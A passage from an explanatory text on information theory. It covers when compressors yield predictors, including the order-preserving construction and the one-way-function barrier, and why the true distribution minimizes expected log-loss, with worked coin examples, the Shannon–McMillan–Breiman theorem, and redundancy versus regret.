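so each extra bit halves the weight. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a forecast. With an alphabet of bytes, each forecast takes 257 runs of the compressor, however many continuations are possible. The method works with any compressor, including gzip, a common program for shrinking files.

This is the ratio-and-normalize repair that Hutter analyzed, with $2^{-\ell}$ as the family of distributions. It is exact only for the last symbol of a sequence of known length. For example, after 1110111 in the code above, a final 1 gives an 8-bit codeword and a final 0 gives a 9-bit codeword, so the forecast for a 1 is 2/3. This is the conditional probability under the code's own distribution. (Laplace's rule gives 7/9.) Goldberg and colleagues show that the average error of such a last-step forecast, measured by KL divergence, is at most the KL divergence for the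 whole sequence. This is useful for tasks such as labeling an image, where the image comes first and only the label has to be predicted.

For earlier symbols, the code's distribution depends on the lengths of all complete continuations, whereas the shortcut uses only the length of an unfinished file. Mazor and colleagues give an example of the error this causes, in which each symbol is independently 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. File lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio of the shortcut's two weights is always a power of two. The shortcut can therefore forecast a zero with probability 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5, but never 0.6.

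The best available choice is 2/3, which has an expected extra loss of 0.014 bits at every step, or at least 14,000 bits over a million symbols. The arithmetic coder that supplied the lengths can be within 2 bits of the entropy for the whole million, so nearly all of the extra loss comes from converting the lengths to probabilities. Lengths in whole bytes are worse, because each extra byte divides a weight by 256.

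Delétang and colleagues tested the shortcut by using gzip to complete photographs. They gave it the first 250 pixels of each row and generated the other 250 one at a time, treating the rows as independent. They did the same with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Neither produced a coherent picture. Chinchilla's continuations looked plausible at first and degraded as errors accumulated, while gzip's were much noisier.

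"Language Modeling Is Compression" points to a bias in looking only one step ahead. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a reference to an earlier copy. The saving may appear only once the whole string is there, so a conversion that adds one byte at a time can miss it. The comparison with Chinchilla doesn't isolate this problem, though, because gzip also compresses images less well and would probably have been the worse predictor under any conversion.

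### Compressors that preserve order

Mazor and colleagues found that an exact and fast conversion exists for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, which they call "monotone". In such a compressor, whenever one sequence comes before another alphabetically, its codeword also comes before the other's codeword. Arithmetic coding has this property because it works in alphabetical order, but Shannon's code, which sorts the messages by probability, generally doesn't.

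Their main theorem covers both directions. It requires the code to be prefix-free, and "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the sequence length.

- From an efficient predictor whose expected log-loss is within $\delta$ bits of the entropy, we can build an efficient order-preserving compressor whose expected length is within $\delta + 2$ bits of the entropy.
- From an efficient order-preserving compressor whose expected length is within $\delta$ bits of the entropy, we can build an efficient predictor whose expected log-loss is also within $\delta$ bits of it.

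Arithmetic coding proves the first part, and its rounding accounts for the 2 bits. No construction can remove the gap entirely, because a prefix-free code for two or more sequences must use at least one bit for each, even one that is almost certain.

The construction for the second part decodes a string of $L$ random bits, where $L$ is the length of the longest codeword. If the string begins with a codeword, the output is the sequence that codeword stands for. Otherwise, the output is the last sequence, in alphabetical order, whose codeword comes before the string, or the first sequence if there is none.

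A string of random bits begins with the codeword for $x$ with probability $2^{-\ell(x)}$, so this process outputs $x$ with at least that probability. If we use the output probabilities as $Q$, the log-loss is again at most the code length. The strings that begin with no codeword have the probability that the Kraft sum leaves unused, and the process gives that probability to neighboring sequences instead of dividing by $Z$.

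One order-preserving code for binary sequences of length two assigns the codeword 0 to 00, 100 to 01, 101 to 10 and 110 to 11. For this code, $L$ is 3.

| Random bits | Codeword at the start | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0 | 00 |
| 100 | 100 | 01 |
| 101 | 101 | 10 |
| 110 | 110 | 11 |
| 111 | none | 11 |

The outputs in the table are in alphabetical order, so all the random strings that lead to outputs beginning with 0 form one unbroken block, from 000 to 100. The block contains five of the eight strings, so the probability that the first symbol is 0 is 5/8. Four of those five strings give 00, so after a first 0, the probability of another is 4/5.

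Order preservation makes this quick for long sequences, because we can find the ends of a block by binary search. At each step, we try the middle string, check whether its output comes too early or too late in alphabetical order, and discard half of the remaining strings. With strings of 1,000 bits, finding one end takes about 1,000 trials, although there are $2^{1000}$ strings. The number of strings in the block, divided by $2^L$, is the probability that a sequence begins with the given symbols, and the ratio of two such probabilities is a next-step forecast. Binary search also works for decoding, so any efficient order-preserving encoder comes with an efficient decoder.

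Each forecast takes account of complete sequences, so rounding the code lengths adds to the loss only once. For the source with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, an arithmetic coder with the right probabilities has an expected code length within 2 bits of the entropy, so the predictor built from it loses at most 2 extra bits in expectation over a million symbols, compared with at least 14,000 for the shortcut.

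Mazor and colleagues suggest that the order requirement explains why predictors built from compressors have performed poorly in practice, but it can be only part of the explanation. In their own example with 0.6 and 0.4, the shortcut fails even with an arithmetic coder, which preserves order.

### One-way functions

Some other method might convert every efficient compressor into a predictor without the order requirement. Whether such a method exists depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute a one-way function $f(x)$ for every input $x$. But if $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, any efficient algorithm given $f(x)$ has only a tiny chance of finding an input with that output, and the chance shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. Multiplication is the usual candidate. A computer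 can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

Much of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Inverting a one-way function is such a problem, because anyone can check a proposed input by computing the function on it. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not show that one-way functions exist, because they must be hard to invert on random inputs, not just on the worst ones.

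If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. These are efficient programs that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Mazor and colleagues use a generator $g$ that turns $n$ bits into $2n$. Their source draws a random $n$-bit string $x$ and outputs $g(x)$ followed by $x$, for a total of $3n$ bits.

This source is easy to compress: the compressor keeps only $x$, and the decompressor recomputes $g(x)$. The file always has $n$ bits, which equals the entropy. But a predictor must forecast the $2n$ bits of $g(x)$ before it receives $x$, and no efficient predictor can do much better on them than guessing. For $n = 1{,}000$, the file has 1,000 bits, while an efficient predictor has an expected loss of about 2,000 bits on $g(x)$ alone. By the theorem, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and all large $n$, the expected loss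 of every efficient predictor exceeds the entropy by at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ bits.

The proof uses a good predictor to build a test that distinguishes the generator's outputs from random bits. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and suppose that an efficient predictor had an expected extra loss below $0.9n$ bits. The entropy of $g(x)$ is at most $n$, so the predictor's expected loss on the first $2n$ bits would be below $1.9n$. The test flags any string of $2n$ bits on which the predictor loses at most $2n - 5$ bits. The predictor assigns each flagged string at least $2^5 = 32$ times the average probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so at most 1 in 32 strings can be flagged. The test therefore flags at most 3.1% of truly random strings. But it must flag at least 4.9% of the generator's outputs once $n$ is large, because otherwise the unflagged outputs, which each lose more than $2n -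 5$ bits, would push the average loss above $1.9n$. This difference contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator, because the test is efficient.

This compressor defines exactly the true distribution, because each of the $2^n$ possible outputs has an $n$-bit codeword. It therefore contains a perfect predictor, but no efficient program can extract that predictor.

The code also fails to preserve order. Sorting the sequences alphabetically sorts them by $g(x)$, while sorting the codewords sorts them by $x$, and $g$ scrambles one order relative to the other. If the source sent $x$ first, prediction would be easy, with a loss of 1 bit on each of the first $n$ symbols and 0 bits on the rest, because the predictor could compute $g(x)$ from $x$. By the chain rule, the ideal total loss is $n$ bits in either order, but the forecasts are harder to compute when $g(x)$ comes first.

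Goldberg and colleagues describe a different condition, due to Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima, that takes account of this direction. Suppose a sequence is divided into short blocks, and an efficient program can reconstruct each block from a short description and the earlier blocks. If the lengths of these descriptions add up, on average, to about the entropy plus a small allowance per block, then an efficient program can generate the sequence symbol by symbol with approximately the right probabilities. The converse also holds. The result requires no assumption about one-way functions, but it guarantees only a fixed level of accuracy, and whether it can be extended efficiently to arbitrarily fine accuracy is an open problem. For the source above, the blocks of $g(x)$ have no such short descriptions, although the whole sequence has one.

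### What would follow if one-way functions did not exist

Without one-way functions, order preservation would hardly matter. Mazor and colleagues prove that every efficient compressor, order-preserving or not, would then yield an efficient predictor that is almost as good. (Strictly, the theorem also rules out functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths but not at all large ones.)

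The construction again begins by decoding random bits, which requires only an efficient decoder and generates sequences with roughly the right probabilities. To predict the next symbol after a given beginning, we would need to find random bits that decode to a sequence with that beginning and see how the output continues. Finding them means inverting the function that maps the random bits to the start of the output. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that this can be done well enough for prediction if no function is one-way.

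The guarantee is slightly weaker than for order-preserving compressors. The efficient predictor gives every event a probability within a small $\varepsilon$ of the one given by a predictor whose expected log-loss is within $\delta$ bits of the entropy. This doesn't limit the difference in their log-loss, because one could give probability 0 to a rare sequence that the other gives a small positive probability.

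If one-way functions did not exist, encryption schemes that rely on them would also become breakable in principle. Goldberg and colleagues describe a theorem about learning in which an efficient random procedure secretly picks a program that generates data. Without one-way functions, an efficient learner could almost always recover a close approximation to the program's distribution from samples of its output alone.

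## Why does the true distribution have the lowest expected log-loss?

Suppose a coin lands on one with probability 0.8 and the tosses are independent. A predictor that forecasts 0.6 for every toss has an expected log-loss of 0.854 bits per symbol. A predictor that forecasts 0.8 has an expected log-loss of 0.722 bits per symbol, and no other forecast does as well. For any true distribution P, the expected log-loss of a predictor Q is the entropy of P plus a penalty that is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so P has the lowest expected log-loss.

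### Entropy plus KL divergence

To get the expected log-loss, we weight each outcome's loss by its true probability and split the result into two sums:

$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)} + \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The two logarithms on the right add up to the one on the left, so the equation holds for every P and Q. The sum of the $\log_2 (1/P(x))$ terms is the entropy $H(P)$, which doesn't depend on Q. The remaining sum is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the only part that a better predictor can reduce.

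The proof that KL divergence is never negative needs one fact about logarithms: $\ln z \le z - 1$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Put $z = Q(x)/P(x)$ and sum over the outcomes that P can produce:

$$\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x Q(x) - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

The left side is minus the KL divergence in nats, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if $Q(x) = P(x)$ for every outcome that P can produce. Those probabilities add up to one, so Q assigns zero probability to every other outcome and must be the same distribution as P.

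For the coin, the ratio $z$ is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a one and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a zero. Their natural logarithms are −0.288 and 0.693. The average of these logarithms, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is −0.0915, so the KL divergence is 0.0915 nats, or 0.132 bits.

| Forecast for a one (truth 0.8) | Expected log-loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 0.854 | 0.132 |
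| 0.7 | 0.759 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.786 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 1.340 | 0.618 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The forecasts 0.7 and 0.9 are equally far from the true probability of 0.8, but 0.9 has the larger divergence because it gives a zero only half its true probability. Divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. It is 0.132 bits for a truth of 0.8 and a forecast of 0.6, but 0.151 bits for a truth of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.8.

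A scoring rule assigns a loss to each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by forecasting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher expected loss. The proof above shows that log-loss is strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to McCarthy, who in 1956 looked for penalties that make an honest forecast the best one. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) later generalized his description of all proper rules.

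An improper rule rewards misreporting. For example, let the loss be one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes that a one has probability 0.8 and forecasts $q$ then expects a loss of $0.8 - 0.6q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$, so the best strategy is to claim certainty. Log-loss and the squared-error score that Brier introduced in 1950 both avoid this because they are strictly proper.

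### How the excess divides over a sequence

An "outcome" in the proof can be a whole sequence, so P also has the lowest expected total log-loss over $n$ symbols. By the chain rule, the ratio of P's probability for the sequence to Q's is the product of the next-step ratios. Taking logarithms and then expectations under P gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\,\|\,Q_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\big)\Big],$$

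where $P_n$ and $Q_n$ are the distributions over sequences of length $n$, and the expectation is over the earlier symbols. The constant forecast of 0.6 loses an extra 0.132 bits in every round, so its expected excess over 1,000 symbols is 132 bits.

The excess varies from round to round when the predictor learns. Laplace's rule forecasts 1/2 in the first round, for an expected excess of 0.278 bits. In the second round it forecasts 2/3 if the first toss was a one and 1/3 if it was a zero. These forecasts have divergences of 0.063 and 0.663 bits and occur with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected excess is 0.183 bits. In the third round it is 0.134 bits. The total over the three rounds is 0.595 bits, which matches a direct calculation over the eight possible sequences of length three.

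Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the total is zero only if Q gives the right forecast after every history that P can produce. A wrong forecast adds to the total in proportion to the probability of its history. If Q forecasts 0.6 instead of 0.8 only after a history with probability 1%, the expected excess loss in that round is 0.0013 bits.

The best forecast also depends on what information the predictor can use. Consider a source whose first symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and whose later symbols each repeat the previous one with probability 0.9. A predictor that uses the previous symbol should forecast a repeat with probability 0.9, and its expected loss is 0.469 bits per symbol after the first. A predictor with no memory should give each symbol probability 1/2, because zeros and ones are equally common, and its expected loss is 1 bit per symbol. Ziegel gives the general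 theorem that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the distribution of the outcome given the available information.

### No code can beat the entropy on average

The same inequality limits how far a compressor can shrink data. For a uniquely decodable code with codeword lengths $\ell(x)$ and Kraft sum $Z$, let $Q(x) = 2^{-\ell(x)}/Z$ as in the last section. Rearranging the formula there for the divergence of this distribution gives

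$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \log_2 Z.$$

The divergence is at least zero, and so is $-\log_2 Z$, because $Z$ is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. The expected length is therefore never below the entropy. It equals the entropy only if every codeword is exactly as long as P's log-loss for its message, as in the four-letter code with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

Shannon proved the lower bound in 1948, but Goldberg and colleagues point out that he didn't state it for uniquely decodable codes. The version for those codes depends on McMillan's 1956 theorem.

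A compressor that isn't uniquely decodable can have an average length below the entropy, but not by much. If all 256 binary sequences of length eight are equally likely, their entropy is 8 bits, but the scheme in the last section that gives them the 256 shortest strings has an average length of 6.04 bits. For binary sequences of length $n$, $Z$ is at most $n+1$ in such a scheme, so the saving is at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, which is less than 10 bits for 1,000 symbols. The saving per symbol approaches zero as $n$ grows. *Entropy and Compression* (2019) credits Khinchin with the first proof that entropy is a long-run lower bound for any compressor that gives different sequences different files.

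### When a wrong predictor wins

The true distribution P has the lowest expected log-loss, but a wrong predictor Q can have a lower log-loss on the sequence that actually occurs. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 0.8 and Q forecasts 0.6. Each 1 adds $\log_2(0.8/0.6) = 0.415$ bits more to Q's total loss than to P's, and each 0 adds $\log_2(0.4/0.2) = 1$ bit more to P's than to Q's. Q therefore has the lower loss whenever 1s make up less than 70.7% of the sequence. In eight tosses, this requires at most five 1s, which has a probability of 20%. The probability that Q has the lower loss falls to about 1.1% in 100 tosses and to less than one in a billion in 1,000 tosses.

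A simple bound covers every predictor, including ones far more elaborate than a constant forecast. Under P, the chance that Q's total log-loss is at least $k$ bits lower than P's is at most $2^{-k}$. To prove it, let $A$ be the set of sequences of length $n$ on which this happens. For every $x$ in $A$, $Q(x)$ is at least $2^k P(x)$, so $P(x) \le 2^{-k} Q(x)$. Adding these up over $A$ gives

$$P(A) \le 2^{-k}\,Q(A) \le 2^{-k},$$

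because Q's probabilities add up to at most one. The length $n$ doesn't appear in the result. A lead of 10 bits over the true distribution has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and a lead of 20 bits at most about one in a million, whether the sequence has 50 symbols or 50 million. By Ville's inequality, which appeared earlier as a limit on a gambler's winnings, the bound even covers the chance that Q is *ever* $k$ bits ahead.

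The bound is loose for the two coin forecasts. Q leads by 2 bits or more after eight tosses with probability 5.6%, while the bound is 25%. But some predictors reach the bound exactly. Suppose the coin is fair and Q gives probability 1 to a one on each of the first three tosses and 1/2 after that. The first three tosses are all ones with probability 1/8, which equals the bound for a 3-bit lead, and Q then finishes exactly 3 bits ahead. Otherwise its loss is infinite.

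The bound also allows a wrong predictor to win most of the time if its margin is small. Suppose a source picks one of four letters with equal probability, and Q gives 1/3 to each of A, B and C and 0 to D. Q wins by 0.415 bits three times out of four, the most the bound allows, since $2^{-0.415} \approx 3/4$. A lead of a whole bit can occur at most half the time. Feder (1992), in *A note on the competitive optimality of the Huffman code*, starts from a bound of this kind and proves that, with an allowance of one bit, no rival code is shorter than the Huffman code more often than it is longer.

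We can also use the bound to test a proposed P. If some predictor beats P by 20 bits, then either P is not the true distribution or an event with probability less than one in a million has happened. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* is a book-length treatment of this idea.

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is an e-value for the hypothesis $P$. The 2024 book explains that rejecting the hypothesis whenever the e-value exceeds $1/\alpha$ keeps the chance of a false rejection at or below $\alpha$. For a 5% test the ratio must exceed 20, so $Q$'s total log-loss on $x$ must be more than about 4.32 bits lower than $P$'s.

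The rival Q can be an ordinary compressor. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes how, in 2005, Ryabko and Monarev compressed the output of standard random number generators with programs such as zip and found substantial savings. If the generator's bits behaved like fair coin tosses, P's log-loss on $n$ of them would be exactly $n$ bits, so the number of bits that zip saves is its lead over P. For fair coin tosses, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* proves the bound by counting. Fewer than $2^{n-k}$ binary strings are shorter than $n-k$ bits, so a code can shorten fewer than one in $2^k$ of the $2^n$ sequences by more than $k$ bits.

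### Long sequences and the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem

Chance matters less as the sequence grows, even when both predictors are wrong. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example of two people who encode the same data without knowing the true distribution. If the symbols are independent, each person's average log-loss converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers, so the person with the lower expected loss eventually has the shorter file. Suppose one of two possible symbols has a true probability of 0.8, and the two people forecast 0.7 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.7 saves an expected 27 bits per 1,000 symbols. After 1,000 symbols, the forecast of 0.9 still has about a 14% chance of producing the shorter file, but after 10,000 the chance is less than 0.1%.

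The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem extends this convergence to sources whose symbols depend on one another. If the source is stationary and ergodic and has a finite alphabet, then with probability 1

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\to\; H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy rate, the limit of the entropy of the first $n$ symbols divided by $n$. The left side is P's average log-loss. For the sticky source, the first symbol has an entropy of 1 bit and each later one adds 0.469, so $H$ is 0.469 bits per symbol.

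"With probability 1" allows exceptions. A coin with probability 0.8 of a one could produce ones forever, and P's average log-loss would then stay at 0.322 bits. All such exceptional sequences together have probability 0. A run of 1,000 ones is the most probable sequence of that length, but sequences with about 800 ones are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. Shannon showed that the number of most probable sequences of length $n$ needed to reach a total probability $q$ is roughly $2^{nH}$ for any fixed $q$ between 0 and 1.

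According to *The Entropy Ergodic Theorem*, Shannon proved the theorem with a weaker form of convergence for ergodic Markov sources, in which each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. McMillan extended this result to all stationary ergodic sources, and Breiman proved that the convergence holds with probability 1.

Algoet and Cover, in *Sandwich Proof of AEP*, derive the theorem from the $2^{-k}$ bound (AEP stands for "asymptotic equipartition property", another name for the result). Take any small $\varepsilon$. The chance that a rival leads the true distribution by $\varepsilon n$ bits after $n$ symbols is at most $2^{-\varepsilon n}$. These chances have a finite sum over all $n$, so with probability 1 such a lead occurs at only finitely many lengths. In the long run, then, no rival's average log-loss can fall below P's by any fixed amount. The proof applies this twice:

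1. Let the rival be a version of P that looks back only $m$ symbols. By the ergodic theorem, which generalizes the law of large numbers to stationary ergodic sources, its average loss converges to $H_m$, the entropy of a symbol given the $m$ before it. P's long-run average is therefore at most $H_m$.
2. Now let P be the rival of a predictor that also knows every symbol from before the sequence began, back to the infinite past. Given that past, this better-informed predictor is the true distribution, and its average loss converges to a limit $H_\infty$. P's long-run average is therefore at least $H_\infty$.

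As $m$ grows, $H_m$ falls to $H_\infty$, so the two bounds force P's average log-loss to $H_\infty$. For the sticky source, $H_0$ is 1 bit and $H_m$ is 0.469 bits for every $m \ge 1$, so the bounds meet once the predictor conditions on one previous symbol.

### What the conditions rule out

A source is stationary if the probability of any pattern is the same wherever in the sequence we look for it. Without this condition, the average log-loss may never converge. For example, a source might generate blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternating between fair coin tosses and all zeros. P's log-loss is 1 bit per symbol in the coin blocks and 0 in the others. Each block is about as long as everything before it, so P's average log-loss keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit.

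The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than stationarity. A source that alternates between a fair coin and the 0.8 coin isn't stationary, but P's average log-loss still converges to 0.861 bits, the mean of the two entropies. Algoet and Cover prove a version for ergodic sources that are stationary only on average in the long run.

A stationary source is ergodic if it can't be described as a random choice, made once at the start, between two different stationary sources. Long sequences from an ergodic source all have the same long-run frequencies. Suppose instead that someone picks either the fair coin or the 0.8 coin at random and tosses it forever. This source is stationary but not ergodic, and its entropy rate is again 0.861 bits. P's average log-loss converges to 1 bit if the person picked the fair coin and to 0.722 bits otherwise, so it never converges to the entropy rate. Grondin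 (2026), in *Stability of the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman Theorem under Sublinear Parsings*, states the general result that, for any stationary source over a finite alphabet, P's average log-loss converges with probability 1 to a limit that may depend on the sequence, and the expected value of that limit is the entropy rate.

Grondin also studies cutting the sequence into blocks and restarting the predictor in each one, so that it forgets everything before the cut. The average loss still converges to the same limit if the number of blocks grows more slowly than the number of symbols, even if the cuts are chosen after seeing the data to make the forecasts as bad as possible. If the number of blocks grows in proportion to the length, the average may not converge to that limit. In the sticky source, each restart replaces an average loss of 0.469 bits with a loss of 1 bit. Cutting every 100 symbols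 therefore adds 0.0053 bits per symbol at any sequence length, while cutting a sequence of $n$ symbols into $\sqrt{n}$ blocks adds an amount per symbol that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

The theorem implies a limit on how compactly long sequences can be stored. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compressing stationary ergodic sources* considers a compressor that must fit $n$ symbols into $nR$ bits and fails if it can't recover them. As $n$ grows, the best compressor's chance of failure goes to 0 if $R$ is above the entropy rate and to 1 if $R$ is below it. For long sequences from the sticky source, 0.48 bits per symbol are enough and 0.46 are not.

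### When no available predictor equals P

In practice we choose from a limited class of predictors, which may not include P. The entropy of P is the same for every Q, so the predictor with the lowest expected log-loss is the one with the smallest KL divergence from P. For example, if the true probability is 0.8 and the class contains only the forecasts 0.68 and 0.9, the best forecast is 0.68. Its divergence is 0.052 bits, compared with 0.064 for 0.9, even though 0.9 is closer to 0.8 in absolute difference.

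The closest member can still describe the source poorly. The best constant forecast for the sticky source is 1/2, which exactly matches the overall frequency of ones. But the correct forecast is 0.9 or 0.1 in every round after the first, so the constant forecast has a divergence of 0.531 bits per symbol, and more data won't reduce it. A predictor that has to learn which member is best also has extra loss while it learns, separate from the best member's divergence.

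### Events with probability zero

If Q gives probability 0 to something that P can produce, the divergence is infinite, however rare the event and however good Q is otherwise. By contrast, a predictor that puts 1% of its probability on sequences that never occur, and is otherwise right, has a divergence of only 0.0145 bits.

Two distributions can therefore be very close by other measures and still have an infinite divergence. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that the distance between Q and the true distribution is $\varepsilon$ for binary sequences of length $n$. Averaging Q equally with the uniform distribution makes the divergence finite. The average gives every sequence at least half the probability that Q does, so its loss is at most 1 bit higher than Q's, and its loss on any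 sequence is at most $n+1$ bits. Goldberg and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at most the entropy plus $\varepsilon n$ bits plus a constant. For 1,000 symbols and a distance of 0.01, their proof gives a total excess over the entropy of at most about 13 bits.

### Data already used for fitting

The $2^{-k}$ bound requires Q's probabilities to add up to at most one, a condition that fails if we choose Q after seeing the sequence. In the extreme case, we fit the perfect predictor from the first section, which gives the whole sequence probability 1. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that this happens when we fit Markov chains without a limit on how far back they look.

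Milder fitting can also give a lower log-loss than the true distribution P. When the tosses are independent, the constant forecast that best fits a sequence always does at least as well as P, because P is itself a constant forecast. In large samples, each fitted parameter lowers the total log-loss by about 0.72 bits on average through chance alone. A Markov chain that looks back five symbols has 32 parameters, so after fitting, its total log-loss on tosses of an ordinary coin should be about 23 bits lower than P's. If someone had fixed that chain in advance, the bound would put the chance of such a lead at no more than about 1 in 8 million.

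If we pick the best of $M$ predictors after seeing the data, the bound becomes weaker: the chance that the chosen predictor leads P by $k$ bits or more is at most $M \cdot 2^{-k}$. When we choose among 1,000 predictors, we should therefore subtract about 10 bits from the lead before treating it as evidence against P. For a continuous class, the sum of the best-fit probabilities over all sequences replaces $M$. For constant forecasts and eight tosses this sum is 4.25, as in the calculation for normalized maximum likelihood.

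The other fix is to include the description of the fitted model in the file. With the simple code in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, describing the 32 parameters of the five-symbol chain for 1,000 tosses takes about 325 bits. The chain saves only 23 bits, so the file ends up longer, as it should. Laplace's rule needs no fix, because each of its forecasts uses only earlier symbols.

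### Why a low loss doesn't show that a predictor is close to the truth

A predictor's expected log-loss is the entropy plus the divergence, and measuring the loss gives only their sum. A predictor that forecasts 0.6 for a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.854 bits per symbol. Another predictor forecasts the true probability, 0.72, for a different coin, but its expected loss is slightly higher, at 0.855 bits.

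When two predictors are compared on the same source, the entropy cancels, and the expected difference between their losses is the difference between their divergences. The comparison therefore shows which predictor is closer to P but not how close either one is. The lower loss also estimates the entropy rate from above, because no predictor's long-run average loss can be below the entropy rate. Finding a better predictor lowers the estimate, but failing to find one doesn't show that the estimate is close to the entropy rate. The pseudorandom source in the last section is an extreme case, because if one-way functions exist, every efficient predictor's loss on it stays far above the entropy.

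Goldberg and colleagues give a simpler example, the whole numbers written in binary one after another: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A short program generates this sequence, so some predictor has zero loss on every symbol. But LZ78, a compression algorithm that reaches the entropy rate of every stationary ergodic source, doesn't compress it in the long run. Someone who judged the sequence by LZ78's output would conclude that it is close to random.

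In principle, we could replace the unknown entropy with the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, although no algorithm can compute it in general. Goldberg and colleagues show that if a prefix-free code's expected length is close to the expected Kolmogorov complexity, then the code's distribution is close to P, up to an error that depends on the length of a program that samples from P. For one draw, this error can be larger than the divergence we want to measure, so they code many independent draws together, which spreads the error over all of them.

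We can sometimes show that a predictor is wrong by comparing its average log-loss with the loss its own forecasts imply. If the forecast of 0.6 were right, the average log-loss would be about 0.971 bits, the entropy of a 0.6 coin. On the 0.8 coin it is about 0.854 bits, and over 1,000 symbols that gap is too large to be chance, so the lower loss shows that the forecast is wrong. Merhav and Feder describe a related check from Dawid's work, in which the average forecast for a one should approach the actual share of ones.

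A predictor can pass such checks and still be wrong. On the sticky source, the constant forecast of 1/2 matches the long-run share of ones, and its average log-loss is exactly the 1 bit per symbol that the forecast implies. That loss is still 0.531 bits per symbol above the entropy rate, and we would find this out only by trying a predictor that uses the previous symbol.

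## How much extra loss must a predictor pay when the true distribution is unknown?

For eight tosses of a coin with unknown bias, no predictor can guarantee a total log-loss less than 2.09 bits above that of the best constant forecast. This minimum excess grows roughly as half the logarithm of the sequence length, so it is tiny per symbol for long sequences. For very rich classes of sources, however, no predictor can guarantee a small excess per symbol.

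### Redundancy and regret

There are two ways to measure the extra loss. The first assumes that the true distribution P belongs to a known class, such as coins of every bias. A predictor's redundancy is its expected total log-loss minus that of P, which equals the KL divergence between P and the predictor's distribution. We judge the predictor by its largest redundancy over the class. The second makes no assumption about the source and uses the predictor's regret on every individual sequence.

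Worst-case redundancy never exceeds worst-case regret. On any sequence, the best member of the class in hindsight has a loss no higher than that of the true distribution P, so the predictor's excess loss over P is at most its regret. Redundancy is the average of this excess under P, so it can't be larger than the largest regret.

Minimizing worst-case redundancy and minimizing worst-case regret lead to different predictors even for two coin tosses. The predictor with the smallest worst-case redundancy gives 00 and 11 probability 8/17 each, and 01 and 10 probability 1/34 each. Its expected excess loss is 1.09 bits if the coin always lands on 0, always lands on 1 or is fair, and less for any other bias. But if the sequence 01 occurs, its regret is 3.09 bits, because the best-fitting coin is fair and gives that sequence probability 1/4. NML, which normalizes the best-fit probabilities, has a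 regret of 1.32 bits on all four sequences.

The first of these predictors is a mixture of three coins: always 0, fair and always 1, with weights 15/34, 4/34 and 15/34. Merhav and Feder describe the general result, the redundancy-capacity theorem. The smallest possible worst-case redundancy equals the information that the sequence carries about which source produced it, maximized over priors on the sources. A mixture of the sources weighted by the maximizing prior achieves this minimum.

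For some classes, the gap between minimum regret and minimum redundancy never closes, however long the sequence is. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) shows that the gap is about $d/2$ nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, for normal distributions in $d$ dimensions whose unknown mean lies in a bounded region. The paper also considers an intermediate case, where the data are independent draws from a single distribution that may lie outside the class. The minimum worst-case extra loss then falls to the redundancy level, but NML doesn't achieve it. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) shows that limiting how far the source may stray from the class can give values between minimum redundancy and minimum regret.

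### The log N bound

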